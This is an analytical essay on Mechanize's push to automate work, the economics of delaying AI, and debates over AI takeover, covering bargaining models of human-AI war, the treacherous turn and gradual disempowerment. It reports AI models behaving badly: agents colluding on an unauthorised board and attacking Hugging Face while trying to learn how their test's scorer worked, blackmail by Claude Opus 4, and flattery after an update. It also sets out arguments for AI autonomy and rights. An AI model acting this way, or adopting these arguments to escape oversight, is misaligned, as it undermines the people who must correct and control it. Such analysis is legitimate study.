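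Nobody outside the industry knows these numbers, so the values here are illustrative. If three laboratories each pay Mechanize $5 million a quarter, or $60 million a year in total, and all laboratories together spend $2 billion a year on environments, Mechanize's share is 3 per cent. Better-than-average tasks might raise its effective share to 5 per cent. If *E* is 0.2 and rivals need one year to catch up, the time saved is 0.2 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.01 years, or about four days.

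| Case | Sensitivity (*E*) | Share (*M*) | Years to replace (*L*) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to replace | 0.1 | 2% | 0.5 | 9 hours |
| Middle | 0.2 | 5% | 1 | 4 days |
| Hard to replace | 0.4 | 15% | 2 | 6 weeks |

Only quite generous assumptions give an effect of even a couple of months. The formula ignores the possibility that Mechanize's engineers might otherwise have done similar work elsewhere, perhaps inside a laboratory, which would make the true effect smaller. It also ignores the people and investors that the founders' publicity and the company's high valuation may have drawn into the same business, which would make the effect larger.

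Mechanize may also have affected what form automation takes more than when it arrives. The founders chose to train agents for whole jobs, and to start with software. Drago observes that by making these choices they are steering technology, which they say is impossible. Their customers limit this influence, since a laboratory can decline to buy.

The estimate does not excuse the industry as a whole either. Mechanize is replaceable only because it has rivals. If every environment builder stopped at once, laboratories would have to make all their own tasks, and progress could slow noticeably until they managed it. Each firm can truthfully say that the others would carry on without it, even though together they make a large difference.

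### Accelerating the inevitable

The founders have been open about wanting speed. Besiroglu told the New York Times that they wanted a fully automated economy "as fast as possible", as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job ‘as Fast as Possible’*. Their essay on inevitability ends with an advertisement for software engineers who want to help "accelerate the inevitable".

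Drago argues that if Mechanize's founders truly believed their cause was inevitable, they would not need to recruit for it. He compares them to Marx, who called the revolution a law of history but still wrote a pamphlet to bring it about. He thinks AI is so short of talent that Mechanize needs engineers to believe there is no alternative.

The phrase on the founders' advertisement is odd, but it does not contradict itself. They can believe that full automation is certain and still work to bring it forward, because its date is not certain. A doctor likewise knows that every patient will die and still has reason to treat them, because the date matters.

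This answer also limits the credit the founders can claim. If rivals would have done the same work a few days later, Mechanize has done little harm by hastening automation, but it has also done little to bring forward the longer lives and medical cures that the founders promise. If it has brought those benefits forward by months or years, it has brought any dangers forward by as much, and the founders can no longer defend the work by saying that others would have done it.

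So inevitability alone cannot justify the company. The founders also have to show that full automation is better sooner than later, which they discuss in only a few short paragraphs at the end of their essay.

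## Does delaying advanced AI cost more than it saves?

Mechanize's founders want full automation soon because they expect it to make people far richer and to cure most of what kills them. If they are right, each year of delay means that millions more people die before the cures arrive. But researchers may be able to use that year to make AI less likely to kill everybody. Whether delay is worthwhile depends on the size of both effects and on whose interests count.

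### How growth could feed on itself

Two of the founders, Erdil and Besiroglu, studied the economics of automation while still at Epoch. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), they asked whether AI that can replace workers would make world output grow by more than 30 per cent a year, roughly ten times the usual rate in rich countries.

Labour is unusual among the things an economy needs. Investors can pay for more machines and buildings, but they cannot pay for more adults. If AI does the work, they can expand the workforce by buying chips. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore write output, *Y*, as

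*Y* = *A* × *K*^β

where *A* is the level of technology and *K* is everything that investment can increase, now including workers. If β is 1, doubling *K* doubles output. Research raises *A* at a rate given by

(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^−φ × *I*^λ

where *I* is the amount invested in research. A larger φ means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly as technology advances, and a larger λ means that extra investment does more to speed research up. Growth accelerates if

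λ/φ + β > 1.

Doubling research investment eventually multiplies *A* by 2^(λ/φ). Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ to be 0.32, based on a study of the American economy. If β is 1, doubling both kinds of investment multiplies output by 2^1.32, or about 2.5. The economy then has more than twice as much to invest in the next round, so its growth rate keeps rising. This happens whenever β is above 0.68, because β and λ/φ then add up to more than 1. In today's economy, investment can increase capital but not labour, which puts β at about 0.3. The sum is then about 0.62, too low for growth to keep accelerating in this way.

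Output could grow by 30 per cent a year even without new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that enough computing hardware to match one human brain costs about $15,000. At that price, a society that saved a fifth of its income could add AI workers fast enough to reach that rate. But estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely, and if the hardware cost ten times as much, a society would have to save all its income. The estimate also leaves out the cost of robots, which would raise the saving required, although falling chip prices would lower it.

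Most of the objections concern bottlenecks, such as limited land and energy. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that humanity could use at least a hundred times as much of each as it does now. With growth of 30 per cent a year, a hundredfold expansion takes about 18 years, so these limits would eventually end explosive growth but would not prevent it from starting.

Tasks that AI cannot do are a more serious bottleneck. If people must still do a fraction *f* of all tasks, automating the rest multiplies output by *f*^((1−ρ)/ρ), where ρ is a negative number that is further below zero the harder it is to make up for a shortage of one task with more of another. If *f* is 10 per cent and ρ is −1, output rises a hundredfold. If *f* is 25 per cent and ρ is −2, it rises eightfold, which counts as explosive only if it happens within about eight years. That increase could easily take longer if robots prove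 hard to build or firms cannot trust AI to work unsupervised.

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that if AI can do nearly all work, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not. They admit that they are applying their models far outside tested conditions. Slower growth of 10 per cent a year, which doubles output about every seven years, would still support the case against delay, provided the benefits reach ordinary people.

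### Life after wages

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) explain why they expect people to prosper on investments and government payments after wages collapse. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett had already attributed the collapse to diminishing returns. If AI workers multiply faster than the land, machines and materials they use, each additional worker produces less, and people have to compete for jobs at correspondingly lower wages.

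The founders cite the end of child labour as a precedent for living without wages. Poor farming families needed their children to work until machines made the families rich enough to send them to school, and most countries then banned child labour. Governments in rich countries have also raised social spending from less than 10 per cent of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 per cent.

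They compare the future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 per cent of the workforce and citizens receive a minimum pension of more than $5,700 a month. They say all of humanity could live like Qatari citizens after full automation, with AIs in place of the migrants. If American output and tax revenue both rose tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

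An economy ten times the size of today's could afford the sum, which for about 270 million adults comes to roughly $40 trillion a year, or 13 per cent of output. But the United States now raises much of its revenue from taxes on earnings, and that revenue would shrink as wages fell. For revenue to keep pace with output, Congress would have to tax the owners of capital far more heavily.

Owners might resist redistribution, and workers could no longer pressure them by striking. The founders answer that rich people have less political power than most people think, since otherwise they would already have abolished progressive taxes. Pensioners are good evidence for this view, because in most rich countries they receive large transfers without working. But pensioners can vote, and their children and former colleagues expect pensions of their own. Qatar's citizens are a privileged group, and the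 migrants who do most of the work there don't share their benefits.

The founders limit their reassurance to citizens of rich democracies, who are a minority of the world's people. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay he wrote with the Mechanize investor Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell argues that poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, importing machines and know-how that make underused workers more productive. He expects extreme inequality unless governments agree on a steeply progressive global tax on capital. He also points out that very rich investors, such as a sultan, can buy into some of the most valuable AI companies that are closed to ordinary savers.

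Trammell later questioned one of his premises. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* he observed that people want some things, such as live concerts, partly because other people make them. If they spend enough of their new wealth on such things, wages may not collapse after all. That would help performers and perhaps teachers, but nobody knows how many jobs it would preserve.

### What a year of delay costs

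About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. Suppose that safe AI would have saved them. A year's delay then costs 0.75 per cent of humanity, and it breaks even if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points. That simple result depends on several assumptions:

1. Only people alive today count, and each counts equally. This is a person-affecting view, on which what matters is how an act affects people who exist or will exist anyway.
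2. If the launch goes well, AI prevents all deaths from then on.
3. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once.
4. The chance of its going badly is small to begin with.
5. The delay changes nothing else.

The fourth assumption matters because the people who die during the delay would have lived only if an immediate launch had succeeded. If the starting risk is *p*, a delay must therefore cut the risk by about (1 − *p*) × 0.75 percentage points to break even, or roughly 0.7 points if *p* is 10 per cent. Each row of the table below changes the original assumptions in one respect, except the row that combines longer life with better life. The rows on longer life count years of life rather than deaths and assume that the average person would live another 40 years without AI.

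| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All the original assumptions | 0.75 |
| Starting risk is 50 per cent | 0.38 |
| AI prevents only half of deaths | 0.38 |
| AI adds 20 years to each life | 0.25 |
| AI adds 20 years and makes life twice as good | 1.1 |
| Safe AI would also remove a 0.2 per cent yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 0.95 |
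| Future people together count ten times as much as everyone alive | 0.07 |

On the original assumptions, someone who puts the total risk from AI below 0.75 per cent should reject a year's delay even if it removed all of the risk. At a starting risk of 10 per cent, delay is worthwhile if a year's work removes about one-fifteenth of the danger. At 50 per cent, removing less than one-hundredth is enough. People who disagree about delay may therefore share the same values and differ only on how dangerous they think AI is.

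In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) gives two examples that fit this arithmetic. He would accept a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. On the original assumptions, a ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by about 7.5 points to be worthwhile. Barnett says nearly a billion people would die in that decade, but the present death rate gives about 600 million.

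He favours acceleration because he thinks the risk of extinction is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. He thinks aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safe because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. This is a good reason to doubt that researchers can make AI safe by thinking about it in isolation. But engineers could learn from air crashes because no crash threatened humanity as a whole. If the worst failure of AI would kill everyone, people have to learn from smaller failures first, and they may need time between generations of systems to do so.

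### Counting people not yet born

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for patience in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). If humanity survives and settles other parts of the universe, far more than 10^23 people could live in the future, according to Barnett's account of the essay. Even with 10^23 future people, cutting extinction risk by one part in a trillion would save 100 billion lives in expectation, more than twelve times the number of people now alive.

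On this view, even a long delay loses very little. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, starting a year late loses about a billionth of its value, so cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years. Speed still has value, but almost any real gain in safety justifies waiting.

Barnett objects that nobody can predict a policy's effects over such long periods, and that people would laugh at a housing policy defended this way. Extinction is unusual, though, because we can easily predict that there would be no more people. Barnett's stronger point is that these huge numbers are relevant only if delay changes the long-run outcome rather than just postponing it. He also argues that AIs which replaced humanity might build a valuable civilisation, in which case human extinction would not destroy all of the future's value.

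Many people who would not count 10^23 hypothetical lives, as Bostrom does, might still find it reasonable to give all future people combined ten times the weight of everyone alive today. In the table, that weight lowers the break-even point from 0.75 to 0.07 percentage points.

### Bostrom's later calculation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom returns to the choice he examined in *Astronomical Waste* 23 years earlier, this time from the standpoint of people alive today. He does not retract the earlier argument, and leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because a healthy player can decline to play.

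He begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. The average person has about 40 years left. He estimates that life expectancy would be around 1,400 years if AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching raises expected lifespan if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that everyone dies, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33 per cent.

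This startling figure says little about delay, because it compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom therefore adds safety work that shrinks the risk over time. In his basic model the best date to launch is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p*₀ is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the logarithm is zero or negative, the best date is today. Otherwise people should wait until the risk falls to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

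If the risk is 50 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, then with Bostrom's death rates the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent, a little over nine years from now. The best wait is shorter if safety work is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because most of the risk is soon removed.

Bostrom's death rate overstates the harm of waiting. He sets *m*₀ at 2.5 per cent a year, the constant rate at which people would live another 40 years on average. But he also gives the world's deaths as 170,000 a day, which is about 0.75 per cent of the population a year. At that rate, the best wait in the same example is about 20 years, until the risk falls to 6 per cent. The best answer probably lies between the two, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age.

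In further versions of the model, valuing distant years less usually lengthens the optimal wait, as does valuing the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth. A large improvement in the quality of life shortens it. Old, sick and poor people generally gain more from an early launch than young and comfortable people, and Bostrom suggests that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch.

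Bostrom also argues that the timing of a pause matters as much as its length. Researchers will learn more about safety in the first months after they have a system capable of AGI than in the same number of months before, because they can test the system and use it to help them. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then being ready to pause, perhaps for months or a few years, before full deployment. A badly run pause could drive the work into secret military programmes or become a permanent ban. He concludes that his models do not support any particular policy on their own.

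Bostrom's proposal gives only partial support to a company like Mechanize. It favours building capability quickly, but the benefits depend on someone being able and willing to pause before deployment. Bostrom thinks a leading developer could pause on its own only while it is ahead, and he puts current leads at a few months. If competition prevents a pause, faster development brings the danger closer without the step that was supposed to reduce it.

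Critics dispute Bostrom's account of what existing people want. One objection to *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers often debate, is that people alive today want their children to live well and do not want the world to end. Bostrom replied that love for children favours waiting, but that people also love their ageing parents, which favours hurrying. He defended the person-affecting view only as one part of a more complex ethics. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the paper's accelerationism abhorrent. He is 58, so Bostrom's reasoning gives him more reason to hurry than it gives most people, but he would still rather wait.

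Other commenters pointed to outcomes the models leave out. The people who control AI might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which some would consider worse than death. Ordinary medicine might also find ways to slow ageing. Bostrom accepts that such a breakthrough would justify much longer delays, but he does not estimate how likely it is. Barnett doubts that medical AI could achieve it without AGI. He says more medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI machines in hospitals, because they depended on industries that did not yet exist, such as large-scale production of liquid helium.

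### How much risk is growth worth?

Bostrom's results depend mainly on longer life, whereas the Stanford economist Charles Jones began with income. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he asks when a society should continue with rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In his simpler model, a planner decides how many years to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction.

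If AI makes consumption grow at rate *g* and the yearly risk is δ, running it for *T* years multiplies consumption by e^(*gT*) and leaves humanity a survival chance of e^(−δ*T*). The planner maximises

e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*))

where *c*₀ is consumption today and *u* is the well-being that people get from consumption. The best time to stop is when a year of life is worth *g*/δ times a year's consumption. Lives become more valuable relative to goods as people get richer, so a society that starts by accepting the risk will eventually want to stop.

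If the growth rate is 10 per cent, the yearly extinction risk is 1 per cent, and a year of life is initially worth six years' consumption, the answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption diminishes. Economists measure this with a number, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being.

| γ | Years to run AI | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk |
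|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Economists consider all three values of γ plausible, so the model cannot determine how much risk to accept for the sake of growth. Its results suggest that higher incomes alone are a weak reason to risk extinction, unless people value additional consumption unusually highly.

According to Bostrom's summary, Jones finds that people should tolerate far more risk if AI also lowers death rates. Extra goods matter less to people who already have plenty, but an extra year of healthy life may be worth nearly as much as the one before. If AI only halved death rates, doubling the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 80, expected lifespan would rise as long as the one-off risk of death was below 50 per cent. Mechanize's case for faster development therefore depends much more on medical gains than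 on higher incomes.

In Jones's model, a single planner decides for everyone, and in the simpler version waiting does not make AI any safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model so that a pause could reduce the danger. In August 2025 he reported that an error in his code had produced wrong results for the best length of pause, and that the corrected version favoured pausing in some cases. Jones has since written about how much society should spend to reduce AI's existential risk, in a newer paper listed in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025). If spending can make AI safer without much delay, society has options besides running AI and stopping it.

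### Could faster growth make the world safer?

Before he joined OpenAI, Aschenbrenner wrote *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), which examines when faster growth lowers total risk. The economist Philip Trammell later became a co-author. According to Bostrom's summary, the paper builds on Jones's idea that safety is a luxury good, on which people spend a larger share of their income as they get richer. A society may therefore pass through a "time of perils", when it can build weapons that could destroy it but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth shortens that period.

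A stripped-down version shows the arithmetic. Let *h* be the yearly risk of extinction during the dangerous period, *g* the growth rate, and *R* the factor by which income must rise before society makes itself safe. The period lasts ln(*R*)/*g* years, and the total risk is

1 − e^(−*h* × ln(*R*)/*g*).

If the danger lasts until income quadruples and the yearly risk is 0.2 per cent, growth of 2 per cent a year means 69 dangerous years and a total risk of 13 per cent. Growth of 4 per cent halves the dangerous period and cuts the total risk to 7 per cent. Even if the faster growth raised the yearly risk to 0.3 per cent, the total would be 10 per cent. In this simplified version, doubling the growth rate makes humanity safer unless it at least doubles the yearly risk. Aschenbrenner's full model also allows society to shift research between consumption and safety.

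The argument works better for dangers that last as long as a society stays at a certain stage, such as the risk of nuclear war, than for dangers that come from taking a particular step. If launching superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk whenever it happens, doing it sooner does not lower that risk, and doing it before safety work is ready may raise it. The argument also depends on richer societies spending their money on safety, which rival companies or governments may not do if they fear falling behind.

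In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the danger of launching AGI against the danger of other catastrophes while humanity waits. In his model, humanity should keep waiting as long as another year's work raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than other catastrophes lower the chance of surviving that year. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational to launch with a risk of a few per cent. He also found that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept still greater risks, so better safety techniques might lead them to launch earlier and leave humanity no safer.

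## Why do Mechanize's founders doubt that AI will seize power?

The case for hurrying depends heavily on how likely AI is to overpower or kill everyone. Barnett has put the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5 per cent, if AI transforms the economy this century. Elsewhere he guessed there was maybe a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic takeover within 50 years. On the simple assumptions used above, a 5 per cent risk justifies a year's delay if the delay removes about a seventh of that risk.

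Barnett and his co-founders expect people to foresee problems and correct them. They also expect AIs with different goals to trade rather than fight, because war would leave them worse off. The founders' estimates of the risk are far below those of Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, the best-known pessimists about AI.

### What today's models show

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that present training methods give AIs preferences that nobody can predict. They compare training to evolution, which selected people for survival and reproduction and left them with a taste for ice cream. They think an AI trained to be helpful will likewise have drives that mostly, but not entirely, match helpfulness. Once the AI is powerful enough, they argue, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those drives.

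In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply that evolution is a poor model of training. Evolution can change only genes, which don't store what a person learns during life. Training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly, so behaviour should follow training much more closely. They compare training to upbringing, since a child raised where everybody condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too.

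This is a good objection to the analogy, but the founders' own business shows the objection's limits. If a grader is careless, engineers can train a model to do exactly what the grader rewards and still not get the behaviour they wanted.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail and ChatGPT starting to flatter users after an update as evidence that AIs have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and flattery are human failings, and that models rarely show them. That is a fair objection to the word "alien", but a superhuman AI with the motives of a human blackmailer would still be dangerous.

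The founders' larger complaint is that no observation seems to count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. Millions of people use AI every day, and almost nobody catches a model plotting to kill them. Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence", because developers repeatedly trained them to sound friendly. The founders compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about weaker systems, not for an actual hostile superintelligence as proof, and they say Yudkowsky and Soares have only explained the evidence afterwards.

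The demand is reasonable but awkward for both sides. A friendly AI behaves well while it is weak, but so does a hostile one that expects its developers to retrain it or switch it off for misbehaving. Good behaviour by weak models therefore does little to refute the pessimists or support the founders. The colleague with the cookies is different because we know how people behave when they have the chance to poison an office, whereas nobody has seen how AIs behave when they could seize power.

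Barnett has a better argument. Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it gains strength and attacks later. Barnett claims that language models are already general AIs, and that they do what people want without following this strategy. If he is right, this evidence should become more persuasive as models improve, because a system that could plan a long deception but doesn't is more reassuring than one that couldn't.

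An incident in July 2026 tested this optimism harder than anything the founders had to consider when they wrote. OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

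This incident fits the founders' view in one respect. They had named reward hacking, the pursuit of a high score by unintended means, among the most plausible risks from AI. But they considered it far milder than catastrophe, and here it led hundreds of agents to attack an outside company together. The incident does not show that the agents wanted power for its own sake or could have kept it. The attack did not stay hidden, either. Hugging Face disclosed it within three days of its end, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days after that. A week's delay is tolerable for this kind of break-in, but might not be for agents capable of lasting damage.

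A low rating for misalignment in a system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model, is also limited evidence. The rating applies to one model under the tests and safeguards of the time, so it cannot establish how a much stronger successor would behave.

### Would there be time to correct mistakes?

Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers will get only one try. Engineers can study and fix an AI while it is still too weak to defeat humanity. Once it is strong enough, the fixes must already work, because if they fail, nobody will survive to make more.

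Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp line between AIs that people can easily switch off and AIs that could conquer the world. Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily, yet it could not conquer the world, and they expect AIs to spend a long time in that middle range. They point out that OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

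Developing AI in small steps works well for faults that appear early. The pessimists mostly fear a fault that stays hidden until the AI could act on it successfully, and there will be a first time when it could, however many steps come before. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such AIs to captive dragons, which roast their keepers once grown, whether they grew quickly or slowly. The founders reply that nobody knows whether slow growth makes dragons safer, because dragons don't exist. Gradual AI development would at least give researchers more time to look for hidden motives.

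In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) differs from much of his field on how long they will have. His median estimate is that AI will be able to do all remote work in about 20 years, and he sees about a 30 per cent chance of this happening within ten. He estimates that workers worldwide earn roughly $20 trillion a year from remote work. If the chip maker Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its recent average rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years, but he expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000. He also estimates that in 20 years, spending $10 trillion a year on data centres could buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains.

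Nvidia's revenue has so far grown faster than the slower trend Erdil described. He wrote that the company had been adding about $20 billion of annualised revenue each quarter. At that pace, its quarterly revenue would have risen from about $47 billion in mid-2025 to $67 billion a year later. It reached $96 billion, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). One year of faster growth counts against his 20-year forecast but does not refute it. Erdil had already become less cautious. In an earlier discussion, *AI Timelines*, his median for automating 99 per cent of remote jobs was 40 years, compared with 13 for Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy and 4 for Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI.

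The more important forecast for takeover risk is how suddenly AI might improve. Many people with short timelines expect AI to automate AI research first and then improve itself very quickly. Erdil thinks shortages of computing power and real-world data would hold it back. He sees only about a 10 per cent chance that, at some point in the next decade, progress in algorithms will speed up tenfold for several months without much new hardware. But he expects explosive growth once AI has automated most of the economy. AIs would then be gaining resources faster than any group in history, so the period of gradual change could end just when a sudden shift in power would be most dangerous.

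### Why trade might beat war

Barnett does not think AIs need to share human values for people to be safe. An AI that wanted only paperclips could work for a wage and spend it on paperclips. If it tried to take over the world instead, the plot might leak or fail, and even a successful war would waste resources. He also expects there to be many AIs with different aims, none strong enough to rule alone, and he doubts that copies of the same AI would automatically side with one another. The agents in the July incident did cooperate on a large scale, although they had much less to gain.

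His argument draws on a standard puzzle in political science. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational leaders ever fight, given that war destroys what the two sides could have divided between them.

Suppose humans and a group of AIs dispute resources worth 100. If they fight, the AIs win with probability *p*, and the winner takes whatever remains after the fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the resources. On average, war would leave the AIs with 100*p*(1 − *d*) and humans with 100(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). If *p* is 0.6 and *d* is 0.2, those averages are 48 and 32. Fighting would destroy the other 20, so both sides prefer any settlement that gives the AIs between 48 and 68 and humans the rest. The width of this range always equals the loss from fighting.

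| Situation | AIs' chance of winning | Share that war destroys | Humans' share in a settlement both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal strength | 60% | 20% | 32 to 52 |
| AIs much stronger but dependent on human workers | 99% | 60% | 0.4 to 60.4 |
| AIs much stronger and able to do all the work | 99% | 1% | 1 to 2 |

The second row assumes that killing human workers would destroy about 60 per cent of output, the share that now goes to labour in the United States. *AGI & War* explains that people are the most valuable input to production today, so a conqueror who killed them would lose most of what he was fighting for. Full automation would remove that protection. Humans would still prefer a settlement to war, but the AIs would have to offer them almost nothing for peace.

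The founders could reply that a small share of a vast economy is still a lot. If output grew a hundredfold, 2 per cent of it would be twice everything the world now produces. But the supply of land and raw materials cannot grow as easily as that of software. Housing 8 billion people even as densely as Bangladesh does, at about 1,300 per square kilometre, would take roughly 4 per cent of the world's land. Under the bargaining model, both sides do better than they would in a war, but humans could still end up worse off than they are now.

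### When the bargain fails

Goldstein applied the model to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* and reached a much gloomier conclusion. An online exchange between Barnett and another forum writer, Wei Dai, partly inspired the paper.

Settlements can fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. If the AIs put their chance of winning at 80 per cent, humans put the AIs' chance at 40 per cent, and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, the AIs will hold out for 64 per cent of the resources and humans for 48 per cent. These demands add up to 112 per cent, so no division can satisfy both sides. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are likely because AI abilities are hard to measure and there has been no earlier war between humans and AIs to learn from. Each side may also bluff.

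A rapid shift in power can cause war even if both sides know the odds. Suppose there are two periods, each with resources worth 100, and the AIs' chance of winning a war rises from 20 per cent in the first to 95 per cent in the second. A war in the first period decides who gets the resources of both, and leaves the winner with 160 of the original 200. Humans can therefore expect 0.8 × 160 = 128 from attacking at once.

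If humans keep the peace, the most the AIs can offer them today is the full 100. In the second period the AIs could expect 76 from fighting, so they will insist on at least that much, leaving humans at most 24. Humans would therefore get at most 124 in total, which is less than they could expect from attacking. Both sides would prefer a permanent deal that gave humans 65 in each period, but the AIs would gain by breaking it once they were strong. And if the AIs foresee the attack, they may strike first.

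If the AIs' chance of winning rose only to 40 per cent, humans could get as much as 68 in the second period and peace would be possible. Powell found that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several apparently different causes of war (*War as a Commitment Problem*, 2006). The founders' faith in trade therefore depends on their belief that AI will advance gradually. That faith is hardest to sustain in the explosive economy that Erdil expects after full automation.

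Powell also shows that a state may fight because guarding against an enemy for ever would cost more than eliminating it. Even weak humans could pose such a threat to AIs by building rival AIs with different goals.

Unlike humans and AIs, countries have long experience of living with rivals they cannot sue. Yet Baliga and Sjöström (2024) argue in *Causes of War* that problems enforcing peace treaties raise the risk of war, because either side may exploit a treaty later. Barnett answers that humans and AIs would live under the same laws. He thinks AIs will not want to set a precedent for robbing the old and weak, because every generation of AIs will eventually become obsolete. But AIs could protect old AIs and still rob humans, much as people respect one another's property but not an animal's territory. Barnett replies that humans, unlike animals, can sign contracts and take part in a legal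 system. That difference would protect humans only as long as courts could enforce judgments against AIs.

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) therefore proposed giving AIs legal freedoms so that they would have less reason to deceive people or try to escape. Salib and Goldstein (2026) recommend something similar in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that under present law, humans and AIs each do best by permanently disabling the other, whatever the other does. If AIs could own property, make contracts and sue, the two sides could make a habit of small, profitable trades that neither would want to lose.

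This might work, but it makes peace depend on a legal reform rather than on trade alone. The reform could also speed up the shift in power. If AIs with property rights came to own nearly all capital within a few years, governments would be tempted to tax it away, and the AIs would have a reason to resist.

Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human levels of power. People do not negotiate with the ants whose nests they step on, because the ants can do them almost no harm. Barnett's argument has the same limit. If AIs become that much stronger than everyone else, humans will depend on the AIs' kindness.

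### Losing control without a fight

Even if every bargain holds, humans could still lose control without any AI planning a coup. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AIs take over these roles, that incentive weakens. A firm that leaves its decisions to AI may outcompete one that waits for human managers, and governments may come to neglect their citizens, as some oil-funded ones already do. Each step can look sensible to the people who take it.

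The founders' best arguments do not address the danger that people will gradually lose their influence. Models that obey their users can still displace workers, and slow progress may make the loss of influence harder to notice. Trade does not help much, because people can lose their influence through a long series of voluntary exchanges. Iteration helps only if somebody recognises the loss as a fault and still has enough power to correct it.

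Barnett accepts part of this view. He thinks humans may become relatively powerless beside AIs but still live comfortably. He also thinks a violent takeover may be considerably more likely in the very long run, but he would leave that problem to smarter descendants. Some of those descendants would be AIs, so his plan is safe only if those AIs care what happens to humans or still have something to gain from them.

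## Would a future run by AIs with other values be a catastrophe?

Barnett can accept a future in which humans have little power because he doubts it would be much worse than one in which they keep it. Most people who worry about AI risk assume it would be much worse. They fear unaligned AI successors, which are AIs that gain most of the world's power and have goals humans did not choose. Many would call this outcome an existential catastrophe even if the AIs built a civilisation across the galaxy. Barnett thinks this judgement comes from an unexamined loyalty to the human species.

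### Barnett's argument

Barnett reasons largely as a utilitarian, someone who judges actions by how much they benefit everyone affected and gives no extra weight to one species. He leans towards preference utilitarianism, on which beings benefit when they get what they want. Barnett (2025) therefore argues in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* that an AI with a complex mind and coherent preferences would count morally, whatever it is made of. He does not expect those preferences to be very strange, because developers train AIs on human writing, which is full of ideas about what is worth having. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips might enjoy getting them, much as a person enjoys a luxury watch.

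Barnett thinks the replacement of humanity by AIs would be more like a change of generation than like an asteroid strike that killed everyone, because AIs could carry on a civilisation and the asteroid would leave none. Human values don't last either, since each generation dies and leaves the world to people who disagree with it. Utilitarianism, for example, barely existed 500 years ago. In *The standard case for delaying AI*, Barnett coined the word "shumanity" for the people alive today, who will disappear within about a century whatever happens, along with their particular values.

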